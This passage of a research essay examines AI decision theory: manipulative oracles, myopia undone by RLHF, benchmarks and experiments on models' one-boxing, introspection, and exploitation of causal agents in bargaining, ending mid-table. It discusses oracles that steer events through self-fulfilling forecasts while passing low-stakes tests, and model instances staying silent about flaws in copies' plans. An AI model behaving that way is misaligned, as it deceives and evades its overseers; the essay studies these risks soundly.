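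The choice between causal and acausal reasoning is open in the same way. Rubi and Johannes hope that training will produce a causal oracle by default. But they note that a smart acausal oracle would behave like a causal one on the training examples, then differently later wherever that helped it. They think a causal oracle would be more likely to make an obvious self-fulfilling prophecy at a critical moment. An acausal one could manipulate people more subtly and over a longer time by cooperating with past and future copies of itself.

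### Two oracles that agree until their answers matter

Suppose two battery designs, A and B, are competing to become the standard, and buyers want whichever will win. If a trusted oracle forecasts at least a 50% chance for A, enough buyers choose A to make its chance 80%. If the oracle forecasts less than 50%, A's chance is 30%. The forecasts of 80% and 30%, which come from an example by Rubi and Johannes, are both fixed points.

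The first oracle reports an honest estimate. It starts from the 25% of past contests that designs like A have won. It works out that announcing 25% would give A a 30% chance, so it changes its estimate to 30%. It then finds that announcing 30% would leave A's chance at 30%, so it announces that figure.

The second oracle looks for the announcement with the lowest expected Brier loss. Announcing 80% has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and announcing 30% has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. The oracle therefore announces 80%, and A probably becomes the standard.

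The two oracles always agree on past questions. If the evidence supports a 70% chance that it rained on some day ten years ago, 70% is both the honest estimate and the forecast with the best expected score. Testing the oracles on past questions that developers kept out of training wouldn't distinguish them, because their answers can't affect what already happened.

Rubi and Johannes think the first rule is somewhat more likely to emerge from training because it is simpler. Both oracles have to estimate probabilities, but the second also has to calculate which announcement will score best, and this extra calculation never improves its score in training. This is a reason for some optimism, but the first oracle isn't harmless. If designs like A had won 60% of past contests, it would have settled on 80%, so like Armstrong's deluded oracle, it can push events towards an outcome it doesn't prefer.

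Developers could try to find out which oracle they have by asking questions whose answers have effects, in a low-stakes setting. The battery question would distinguish these two oracles. But a test can distinguish only between rules that lead to different answers on it, and an oracle that steers events only when the stakes are high would pass a low-stakes test.

The argument also doesn't establish how likely the dangerous rules are. A critical commenter on the post thought oracles would obviously be myopic by default and questioned the long discussion of alternatives. The reply granted that myopia is more likely than not under this kind of training. However, nothing in the training pushes towards it, and developers have no reliable test for it. It seems fair to conclude that underspecification gives developers no assurance of safety but doesn't make a manipulative oracle the expected result.

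### Careful credit assignment

Another reply is that developers can choose which forecasts to train the oracle on. Training rewards self-fulfilling answers if people read a forecast, act on it and then train the oracle on whether it came true. Developers can avoid this by using only forecasts that nobody sees until the outcomes are known. A counterfactual oracle follows this policy, learning only from answers that a random device has hidden.

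The counterargument is that a capable oracle could work out by reasoning that self-fulfilling answers exist. It may know that people read its forecasts and how they tend to respond, even if no forecast in its training data affected its own outcome. But knowing this doesn't give the oracle a reason to use it. Training on historical data neither rewards nor penalises using this knowledge, so the original problem returns.

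Hiding answers at random after deployment works better here than using historical data. Training then pushes the second oracle away from announcing 80% to help A win, because that forecast would be too high if buyers never saw it. But training doesn't discourage rules that the oracle can follow without reducing its accuracy on hidden questions, such as choosing between equally good answers to influence what people ask next.

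The policy is also hard to follow. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to want answers to all their important questions, so operators may rephrase a question whose answer was hidden. Suppose the device hides the answer to "What will copper cost in June?" and the operator then asks whether to buy copper now. The oracle says yes, the operator's company buys a lot, and the price rises. Training scores the hidden forecast against the higher price, so it rewards the oracle for a forecast that its own advice made true. To prevent this, developers would have to hide the answers to all related questions together.

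One commenter describes a stranger way for first-principles reasoning to go wrong. An oracle that has to continue a piece of text considers the possibility that a hostile AI has already taken over, studied the oracle's internal workings, and filled the solar system with copies of the one continuation that would make the oracle hostile when it reads its own output. If that happened, almost every copy of the text would continue this way. So the oracle writes the continuation, becomes hostile and makes its prediction true. Another commenter finds this far-fetched and would much rather have this worry than the usual ones about AI agents. The scenario requires the oracle to take a very unlikely history seriously, much like the argument about simulators in a universal prior. Hiding answers might not prevent this, because the oracle's mistake is in its beliefs about where the text came from.

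### How later training can undo myopia

An oracle may also be myopic after its first stage of training and lose that myopia in a later one. A language model such as Claude or GPT first learns to predict the next word of existing text, and each prediction gets its own score. Developers then usually apply *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare whole answers, a second network called a preference model learns to predict their verdicts, and training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the preference model rates highly.

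In a 300-word answer, the first word now gets credit for how the last one turns out. The model can learn to begin with an unlikely word because it leads to an ending people prefer. Ordinary reinforcement learning on long tasks, which MONA was designed to replace, can extend this credit over several hundred steps.

Human feedback can also teach a model to express long-term aims, because people may prefer answers that do. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported early evidence of this in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They used language models to write test questions, including some about giving up a short-term gain for a larger one later, and the models they tested often said they would make this trade. Most of the tendencies they measured grew stronger with model size and with more RLHF. On many of the tests, the preference model favoured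 the more agent-like answer even more than the language models did, so further training would probably have strengthened these tendencies.

The study recorded models' answers to questions, and its 2022 models are long out of date. A model can say it values the future because it imitates people who do, without planning beyond its current answer. The study is better evidence that developers can change such tendencies without intending to. Someone who builds a myopic predictor and then trains it to be a helpful assistant would have to check whether it is still myopic.

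### How well models reason about copies and predictors

Some of the restrictions would be easier to keep if AI systems couldn't follow acausal arguments. Yudkowsky's limited system, for example, might be unable to notice that its choices are linked to another agent's. A model that can follow such an argument may still reject the conclusion, or accept it without acting on it.

In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset with separate questions for capability and attitude. The questions concern Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice gives evidence about what similar agents or predictors do. Capability questions have a correct answer, and might ask what EDT recommends in a certain case. Attitude questions ask what the model itself would do or which theory it finds more convincing.

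The dataset is now part of a benchmark called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it contains 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions. Oesterheld wrote most of them by hand, and a second expert checked every answer to the capability questions. A model that guessed at random would get 40% of these right.

The best result in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) is 98%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so the test can barely distinguish between the strongest models now. It also means that developers can't count on a lack of understanding to keep a frontier model from reasoning acausally.

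DTBench's questions make the task easier than it would be in practice, because they describe the situation, mention the copy or predictor, and offer a list of answers. A model writing software has to notice for itself that another instance is facing the same choice, and a high score on DTBench doesn't show that it would.

### What models say they would do

Perez and colleagues included Newcomb's problem in their tests because developers may ask one instance of a model to look for safety risks in a plan that another instance wrote. An instance that follows EDT might keep quiet about a flaw, since its silence would be evidence that other instances will keep quiet about flaws in its own plans. The models they tested tended to take one box, as EDT recommends.

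Informal tests since then have mostly found the same. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* (2025) reports that every model tested took one box, though none cited functional or updateless decision theory. It warns that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual reasons. One commenter thinks the models are partly repeating what they have read on LessWrong, a forum where one-boxing is popular. Some of the models called the predictor "Omega", a name common on the forum that most philosophers wouldn't use.

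In early 2026, *Every Major LLM Is a 1 Box Smoking Thirder* tested seven models on several puzzles, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven took one box in Newcomb's problem. The six that answered the smoking lesion problem chose to smoke, though Kimi K2.5 did so with low confidence. This combination of answers fits LDT better than CDT or the textbook version of EDT.

A change to the payoffs suggests that some of these answers don't come from applying a theory. In a variant of the test, the opaque box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991, and taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001, or about $1,010, so EDT and LDT recommend taking both. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both, and Qwen declined to answer. Grok calculated roughly these figures and still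 took one box.

The last word of the title refers to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking. A "thirder" thinks that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads. All seven models gave this answer, which is also what the self-indication assumption implies. A CDT agent that reasons this way takes one box in Newcomb's problem if it thinks the predictor may be simulating it. So training such a model to follow CDT might not make it take both boxes.

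### More capable models and one-boxing

In the 2024 dataset, models that did better on its capability questions, or on general tests of ability, were also more likely to take one box. The DTBench team has since found the same pattern in newer models. Across all the models tested, the correlation between capability on the benchmark and disagreement with CDT was about 0.8. It was 0.97 among Anthropic's models alone and 0.55 among OpenAI's.

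Better understanding of individual scenarios doesn't fully explain the link between capability and attitude, as it would if all models leaned towards EDT and the more capable ones just made fewer mistakes in applying it. The team compared capability and attitude questions about the same scenario, and a model's general capability still helped to predict its attitude after they allowed for how well it understood that scenario.

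It is still unclear why more capable models favor CDT less. They may find the arguments against it more convincing, or they may have absorbed more writing from LessWrong. Some companies may also train their models on the output of other companies' models, which would spread one model's views to many others. If good reasoning leads models away from CDT, designers who want a CDT agent will have to work against a growing tendency. If the cause is the training text, they could change the text.

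DTBench is also a limited measure of attitudes because EDT and LDT give the same answer to most of its questions, so a model that rejects CDT could hold either view. When asked directly, the strongest models tend to choose LDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each stated a preference for functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 samples.

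Some of the attitude questions also measure something other than a preference between CDT and EDT. In an example from *Opus 4.7 Part 1: The Model Card*, a programmer asks an AI assistant to check her AI agent's code, and the assistant notices that the agent will learn to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. Asked whether the assistant must warn her, Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as a CDT answer. But a model that prefers EDT could also answer "no" if it thought the assistant had no duty to warn her.

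The wording of a question can even reverse a model's answer. In another informal test, Fable 5 took both boxes when asked in the ordinary way and one box when told to ignore what most philosophers think. Deference to experts may have hidden the model's own reasoning in the first answer, or the instruction may have suggested which answer the user wanted. Either way, a developer who asks a model once for its decision theory learns little about what it will do in a different setting.

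### Training a model towards CDT

The Kimi experiment tested whether training can change a model's decision theory. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a Chinese language model, on stories structured like a twin prisoner's dilemma. In one story, two market traders each decide whether to hold or slash their prices. Kimi plays one trader, and another instance of Kimi reading the same instructions plays the other. If both hold, each gets 1 point, and if both slash, each gets 0. If only one slashes, that trader gets 2 and the other loses 1.

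For each story, the researchers sampled 16 answers from Kimi and graded each by the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15. Suppose Kimi holds in 12 answers and slashes in 4. Each hold is scored against 11 other holds and 4 slashes, so its grade is (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.47. Each slash is scored against 12 holds and 3 other slashes, so its grade is 24/15, or 1.6. The average grade is 0.75. Training makes answers graded above the average more likely and those below it less likely, so Kimi becomes more likely to slash.

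The same happens with any other mixture of answers. If training continues until every answer slashes, each earns 0, although each would have earned 1 if all had held. The grading compares one answer with the rest of the group while keeping the others fixed, which is also how a CDT agent compares its options. This grading resembles the random exploration that taught an EDT agent to ignore its correlation with a predictor.

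Training converged after 70 steps with 32 stories, and it also changed Kimi's answers outside the stories. When the researchers asked Kimi in the abstract which decision theory is correct, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. The net change of 22 was about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT.

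The result is encouraging for a designer who wants a CDT agent, because a modest amount of training moved the model toward CDT. However, most of the EDT answers didn't change. Kimi's new answers also depended on how the question was phrased. After training, it agreed 18 times out of 20 that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, which it had never done before training. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it never said yes, before or after. It could apparently still reach the opposite conclusion when the question mentioned people who hold it.

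The experiment also shows that training for another purpose could change a model's decision theory by accident. Training many agents together might strengthen CDT, and other kinds of training might weaken it. The researchers chose a set-up that would make the effect easy to see. They think companies are very unlikely to train their main models on such stories, and they expect the pressure towards CDT to be weaker and noisier in ordinary training with several agents. Later training aimed at a particular decision theory might also easily override this pressure.

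### Whether models act on acausal reasoning

There is less evidence about what models do than about what they say. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reports a pilot test in which models were less willing to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma than to take one box in Newcomb's problem, though the two problems have a similar structure. A model with a settled rule for such cases would probably treat them alike, so these models may have only learned the popular answer to Newcomb's problem.

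Even a choice in a game is hard to interpret, as the reasoning Kimi wrote before its training had much effect shows. In the story about the traders, Kimi first wrote that cutting its price is better whatever the other trader does. It then wrote that the other trader would reason the same way, so it was in effect choosing for both, and it held its price. But it also wrote that many such puzzles are designed to get a model to cooperate with its copy, so its choice may have come partly from a guess about what the puzzle's author wanted.

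A stronger test would give a model a reason to cooperate with its copies during ordinary work, without mentioning decision theory. Perez and colleagues' concern about plan reviews suggests one. Researchers could insert the same flaw into plans the model believes its copy wrote and plans it believes a different model wrote, then compare how often it reports the flaw. But a model might also fail to report the flaw out of loyalty to its copy or because it shares the copy's blind spots, so researchers would have to rule out both explanations before attributing the failure to acausal reasoning.

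### Whether models can predict themselves

Restrictions on self-prediction also raise the separate question of how well a model can forecast its own outputs. Felix Binder and colleagues tested this in 2024 with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, then trained a second model on the first one's actual behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model's predictions were more accurate, even when the second model was stronger overall. The first model also kept predicting itself accurately after the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour.

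Binder and colleagues took this as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks. The advantage disappeared when the tasks were more complex or differed much from those in training.

Models not trained in self-prediction do worse. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) asks models whether sentences are grammatical and compares their answers with the probabilities they assign to the sentences. According to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'.

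*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tests introspection using a model's sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. A model writes a sentence and judges whether its own temperature was high or low. A different model then makes the same judgement from the prompt and the sentence. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's.

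Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments that had seemed to show models reading their own internal states. In one, a model has to label which influences it more, its stored knowledge or a false statement in the prompt, such as that Rome is the capital of France. Llama 3-70B gave the right label 46% of the time, while a simple classifier given only the two names in each prompt (here, "France" and "Rome") got 50%. The model could therefore have reached its score from the words in the question, without introspecting.

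In the other experiment, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude models and found that they sometimes noticed. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards an idea. Four openly available models often reported this as tampering with their internal activity, even when the instructions explained the difference. They seem to have detected something unusual without knowing what caused it. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models Lindsey used, so the result may not apply to them.

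A different experiment, by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, fares better. They trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a judgement, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Someone who knows how much weight she gives to salary and to location can often predict which job she will take, and a model could predict its choices in the same way. Singh and colleagues note that the reports might come from stored knowledge about the model's habits rather than from observing its reasoning as it happens.

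For a designer who wants an agent with no beliefs about its own choices, it hardly matters whether a forecast of the agent's next act comes from introspection, memory or general knowledge of how language models behave, because any of these forecasts can cause trouble. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a finding that models predict other models better the more similar those models are to them, and that this explains their advantage in predicting themselves. If so, a model could predict a very similar model nearly as well as itself, without special access to its own workings in either case.

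Poor self-prediction also gives little protection against acausal reasoning. In the story about the traders, Kimi at one point predicted that both instances would slash their prices, but then left its own unchanged. It cooperated despite mispredicting its own action. It needed only to believe that both instances would make the same choice, and it had been told in its instructions that the other trader was a copy.

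## Whether the restrictions hold under competition

Even if a restriction works, the restricted system will have to compete with unrestricted agents and products. Rival agents may be able to take its money by predicting what the restriction will make it do. Customers may prefer a product without the restriction, which gives the developer a reason to drop it. Some designs are vulnerable to only one of these pressures. For example, an agent that follows CDT can do almost any ordinary job, so few customers would avoid it, but a rival who can predict it may be able to exploit it.

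### Selling boxes to a CDT agent

A CDT agent usually gets less money than an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't lose anything it already had. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a deal in which a CDT agent loses money on average, even though it could decline and lose nothing.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday, the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box the buyer takes has a 25% chance of containing $3, so it is worth $0.75 on average, which is $0.25 less than he paid. An EDT agent works this out and declines.

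A CDT agent can't affect yesterday's prediction, so it doesn't treat its choice as evidence about what is in the boxes.

1. Let p₁ be the probability that the seller predicted it would buy box 1, p₂ the probability that she predicted box 2, and p₀ the probability that she predicted neither. These add up to 1.
2. Box 1 is full if she predicted box 2 or neither, which has probability p₂ + p₀. Box 2 is full with probability p₁ + p₀.
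3. Together these come to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1. So at least one box is full with a probability of 1/2 or more.
4. That box is worth at least $1.50 on average and costs $1, so buying it seems to gain at least $0.50.

The CDT agent therefore buys a box. Once it has paid, it can take its own choice into account and regrets the purchase. If it accepts the offer a hundred times, it loses about $25. An LCDT agent would also buy, because the seller has already made her prediction, so the purchase has no causal link to her decision that LCDT could cut.

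A second version makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. A CDT agent predicts its own later choices much as an observer would, so on Monday it expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25. It therefore pays the $0.20, although it could have kept all its money by refusing both offers. An EDT agent would also pay on Monday if it knew it would follow CDT on Tuesday.

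Anyone who can predict a CDT agent can profit by making it this seller's offer, whereas few people have a reason to set up Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor gives away a million dollars.

### How a defender of CDT can respond

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that any edge over guessing is enough for the seller if she adjusts the prize, which answers the defence that she can't predict the buyer well enough. Suppose she is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in the box she expects the buyer to leave. The CDT agent thinks one of the boxes is worth at least $1.05, but the box it buys is worth 0.45 × $2.10 on average, or about $0.95. People seem to be at least this predictable. As of October 2020, an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

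A seller can predict the buyer more easily when the buyer is a deterministic program and she has its code, because she can run it and see which box it picks. Even without the code, a seller who can pay to use the same AI model could test it on her offer beforehand.

The buyer could toss a coin to choose a box. If the seller can't predict the coin, she is right only half the time, and the buyer makes $0.50 on average. But CDT never requires the coin toss, because it recommends whichever box seems more likely to be full and is indifferent only if both seem equally likely. The seller can also watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes if she sees one. The buyer then loses money by tossing a coin, so a CDT agent chooses without one and is predictable again.

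Some philosophers add a condition to CDT called *ratifiability*, which requires that a choice still look best once the agent knows it will make that choice. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem meets this condition, but no option in the seller's offer does. If the agent knows it will buy box 1, box 2 looks better, and if it knows it will buy box 2, box 1 looks better. If it knows it will buy neither, both boxes are probably full, so buying either one looks better.

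Another repair has the agent follow the plan it would have committed to before its first decision. On Monday, buying nothing is a better plan than paying $0.20 to cancel the sale, so the agent refuses to pay and avoids the certain loss. But the seller made her prediction on Sunday, so a plan to buy one of the boxes still looks best, and the agent still loses $0.25 on average. The repair also lets trivial decisions change what the agent does later. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans its brain on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. The agent takes one box, because on Thursday it could still have influenced the scan. Without the peppermint decision, its first decision would have come after the scan, and it would have taken both boxes.

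A more promising repair gives the agent several probability distributions and has it judge each option by the distribution under which that option does worst. Box 1 is probably empty under one distribution and box 2 is probably empty under another, so the agent buys neither. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so gains an extra $1,000 under every distribution. This could suit a designer who wants an agent to count only causal influence. An agent with no beliefs about its own choice might need such a rule anyway, since any probability it gave to a box being full would imply something about what it will choose. But an agent that judges by the worst case will also turn down some good deals.

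Experience might also protect the agent. If it buys many boxes and finds only a quarter of them full, it may conclude that buying a box tends to empty it. Demski's agent learned in this way to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The designer would prevent such learning by giving the agent a fixed rule that causes always come before their effects. That rule keeps the agent taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but also buying from the seller.

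Finally, a defender can say that nobody designed CDT for such cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit they can't say much against this, but they still want a theory that works for predictable agents, including AI systems. For a developer, training the agent to refuse this particular trick is easier than finding such a theory, but it won't help much in negotiations, where a rival's predictions are harder to separate from ordinary business.

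### The ultimatum game

The $10 split in Yudkowsky's 2018 discussion with Michael Cohen is an *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes a division and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Yudkowsky's argument that an LDT responder could take nearly everything from a CDT proposer has three steps.

1. The LDT agent can simulate the CDT agent's reasoning. It finds that a CDT agent that expects it to refuse anything below $9.99 will offer $9.99, because a cent is better than nothing.
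2. The LDT agent treats other agents' predictions of it as depending on its own choice of policy. A policy of refusing less than $9.99 therefore looks profitable, and it adopts that policy.
3. The CDT agent predicts this. It could resolve never to offer more than $5, but it regards the LDT agent's policy as something its resolution can't change. It expects the resolution to leave it with nothing, so it offers $9.99.

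LCDT has a different weakness. An LCDT agent assumes that its offer can't affect whether the responder accepts, so it offers one cent. The responder can't extract $9.99 from it by threatening to refuse, but an ordinary responder who would have accepted $4 refuses the cent, so the LCDT agent gets nothing when it could have kept $6. As responders, both CDT and LCDT agents accept an offer of one cent.

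### Son-of-CDT

A CDT agent that can modify itself can have reason to change its decision theory, for example when a predictor is going to examine its code. *Son-of-CDT* is the decision procedure that such an agent would build for its successors.

Suppose a CDT agent rewrites itself at noon. If a predictor will scan it at one o'clock, the rewrite can cause the predictor to fill the opaque box, so the agent builds a successor that takes only that box. If the predictor scanned it at eleven o'clock, the rewrite cannot affect the prediction, so the successor takes both boxes. This successor, Son-of-CDT, therefore behaves like LDT towards predictions the rewrite could influence and like CDT towards all others.

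Cohen asked whether a CDT agent could replace itself with an unexploitable successor before any dangerous rival existed. Yudkowsky thought it could not, because the CDT agent would expect a future LDT agent to keep refusing less than $9.99 whichever successor it faced. The CDT agent would therefore expect a successor that held out for more than a cent to earn nothing, and one that accepted a cent to earn that cent. It would build the one that accepted, so its successors would be exploitable too.

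In reply, Cohen doubted that "Son-of-CDT" picks out a definite group of agents. If it covered every agent created after the first CDT agent, it would cover almost everyone, since some human has presumably followed CDT already. He asked whether LDT agents would still treat another LDT agent fairly if its programmer had an ancestor who followed CDT. He also argued that the successor's design would depend on which rivals the CDT agent expected. If LDT agents would treat some kind of successor fairly, the CDT agent would build that kind.

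Yudkowsky answered that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm, about as well defined as CDT and as easy to exploit. Another participant suggested that a successor could hide its origins, leaving the LDT agent unsure whether it was dealing with a descendant of a CDT agent.

Yudkowsky's argument seems to depend on what the CDT agent can foresee. If an LDT agent refuses $5 from a successor that really won't offer more, it loses $5. Its policy of refusing benefits it only if CDT agents foresee the refusal and respond by building successors that offer more. If no LDT agent exists yet and nobody knows what policies future ones will have, a CDT agent may reasonably expect them to accept $5 from a successor that never offers more. It would then build such a successor for ordinary causal reasons.

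Cohen's fallback was the argument that a sufficiently powerful first system would never face a rival. He admitted that relying on this would concede a good deal. Yudkowsky's own proposal for a limited first system also relies on avoiding contests with rivals.

Part of the restriction is *reflectively stable*, meaning that a CDT agent would keep it if it could rewrite itself. Rewriting itself can't influence a copy in a galaxy that no signal will ever reach, so Son-of-CDT has no reason to cooperate with that copy. A designer who mainly wants to prevent trade with distant civilizations may therefore be able to use CDT, although an agent that thinks it may be in a simulation can still have a causal reason to obey the simulator.

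### How causal agents can cooperate

Yudkowsky's example suggests that CDT agents will do badly against sophisticated rivals. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) argues that CDT agents can get many of the benefits claimed for acausal theories by making commitments that others can check.

Suppose Alice and Bob are CDT agents in a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. Each submits a program to play the game, and the programs can read each other's code. Bob submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If Alice submits the same program, both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If she submits any other program, Bob's defects and she gets at most $1,000. She therefore has an ordinary causal reason to submit the same program. Requiring identical code is fragile, since one extra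 space in Alice's program would make Bob's defect, but other programs can use proof or recursion to check whether the opponent will cooperate.

CDT agents can also prepare for less familiar problems, such as *counterfactual mugging*, in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, committing to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so a CDT agent that can commit by then will. A CDT agent that first learns of the game after the coin lands tails keeps its $100, while an updateless agent still pays.

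A commenter objects that a CDT agent that makes all these commitments has become an LDT agent in practice. DiGiovanni replies that the two still differ when a commitment comes too late to influence anyone's prediction. Competition favours agents that others treat well after observing them, not agents that give something up for benefits they had no chance to receive. DiGiovanni also cites Bell and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that, under some assumptions, one kind of reinforcement learning can settle only on ratifiable policies. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes.

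DiGiovanni's argument is persuasive where agents can verify each other's commitments, but this condition is hard to meet because a company could show a rival one program and run another. The argument also doesn't help with the seller's boxes if the agent first hears of them after the seller has made her prediction.

### Commitment races

In a prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so they only need a way to secure it. Bargaining is harder because the players want different agreements. Suppose two agents must divide 100 units, and they fight and get nothing if their demands total more than 100. An agent that is 70% sure its rival will accept 20 expects 0.7 × 80 = 56 from demanding 80, which is more than the 50 it would get from an even split. If both agents reason this way, both demand 80 and neither gets anything.

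Each agent also has a reason to commit before it learns what the other will demand. Once an agent knows that its rival has irrevocably demanded 80, the best it can do is accept 20. This creates a *commitment race*, in which agents hurry to fix their demands while they know little about each other. Thinking too carefully about a rival can weaken an agent's position, because the rival can foresee that the agent will discover the rival's commitment and give in.

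LDT doesn't solve this problem. Updateless agents can avoid being swayed by what they learn about each other's demands, but DiGiovanni points out that they are then like two players choosing at the same time. They may have different expectations about who will yield. Recommending that everyone make a fair demand and refuse unfair ones doesn't help much either, because an agent can't assume that its rival will adopt this policy or respond to it. The rival may be trying just as hard to avoid being influenced.

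Yudkowsky has suggested a fallback for agents that disagree about what is fair. Each starts from the division it considers fair, then proposes a series of others that are slightly worse for its rival and worse still for itself. Starting from 100 each, for example, an agent might propose 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. The two series should meet at an agreement that wastes some value but avoids a fight. DiGiovanni objects that an agent confident that its rival will back down may refuse to take part. By making conflict less damaging, the procedure could encourage the rival to demand more.

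*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that agents can think for as long as they like, provided they commit before they simulate each other. The post also proposes a rule to limit the damage when demands overlap. Under this rule, an agent that demands 51% of a pie destroys anything its rival takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%.

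If both agents do this, each caps the other at 49% and then destroys 2 more points, because the 47% it ends up with is 4 points short of the 51% it demanded. The rule does little harm when the demands overlap slightly, but it is severe when they overlap more. If both agents demand 60%, each caps the other at 40% and then destroys another 20 points, leaving both with 20%.

The post's author later found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might do better by adding an exception for a stubborn rival that made its commitment without knowing about the exception. Giving in to such a rival avoids a fight, and it doesn't seem to encourage the stubbornness, because the rival didn't expect the agent to give in. But if many agents add this exception, rivals benefit from being stubborn, and the race may start again.

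Commitment races are a further reason to keep an AI from modelling distant superintelligences, since it can't give in to threats it doesn't know about. Avoiding such modelling works poorly against a nearby rival, which can send its demand in a message. An agent that ignored all such messages would be unable to negotiate.

### What self-predicting agents gain

A ban on self-prediction could put an agent at a disadvantage if its rivals learn from their own behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues provide a theory of what such rivals might gain. Their agents form beliefs about *universes*, each combining the agent's own policy with an environment that may contain other agents. What an agent learns about itself can therefore change its predictions about others.

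They measure the link between an agent's policy π and its environment ν by

S = log [w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν))],

where w is the probability the agent gives each possibility at the start. S is zero if the agent treats the two as independent and positive if it expects them to go together.

For example, suppose an agent doesn't know whether it is a holder, which keeps its prices steady, or a slasher, which cuts them. It gives each type a probability of 50%, both for itself and for another trader. Because the other trader runs the same model, the agent gives a probability of 45% to both being holders, 45% to both being slashers, and 5% to each mixed case. If both are holders, S = log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.85 bits.

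A theorem limits an agent's total expected prediction loss to −log w, where w is the starting probability it gave to the true universe. If both traders are holders, the limit is 1.15 bits for an agent that believes the traders are similar and 2 bits for one that treats them as independent. If the traders are actually different types, the first agent's limit rises to 4.32 bits, while the second's stays at 2.

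These are only upper limits, and Meulemans and colleagues note cases where the two kinds of agent make identical predictions. They also prove that recognising similarity can't increase the average loss across universes, weighted by the agent's own starting beliefs. This advantage depends on those beliefs being roughly right.

The agent cooperates more because it treats its own choice as evidence of the other player's, as evidential decision theory (EDT) does. Suppose that in a twin prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. If the other player matches the agent's choice with probability m, cooperating is worth 2m on average and defecting is worth 3 − 2m, so the agent cooperates if m is above 75%. A rival can therefore get 3 by convincing the agent that they are similar and then defecting.

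The paper's main guarantee is that the agents' behaviour approaches a *subjective embedded equilibrium* if their beliefs give some probability to the true universe. In this equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its beliefs about the world, itself and how similar the agents are. This does not guarantee cooperation, and the beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agents never try. The agents reach an equilibrium based on their true similarities only under further conditions.

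The theory also suggests that a designer could allow self-prediction but make the agent treat its policy and its environment as independent. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an agent behaves like an ordinary agent that keeps itself out of its model of the world. However, they also prove that a universal prior, which favours simple universes, never treats the two as independent, because a world of similar agents takes less information to describe. Imposing independence could therefore make the agent worse at predicting its copies. The designer could avoid this by letting the agent use its similarity to other agents when it predicts them but not when it chooses actions, much as LCDT uses the full causal graph for predictions and the cut graph for choices.

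A developer may not lose much if copies of its own agent don't cooperate acausally, because it can give them a shared goal. In the last example, cooperating raises the total payoff from 3 to 4 if the other copy cooperates and from 2 to 3 if it defects, so a CDT agent that wants the highest total would cooperate. Losses would be larger when copies represent different customers and can't make enforceable agreements.

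### What each restriction costs its developer

In the market, a restriction is mainly a problem if it stops a product from doing work that customers would pay for. The table gives rough judgements of how much each restriction would do this, based on how it works.

| Restriction | What the developer gives up | Likely commercial cost |
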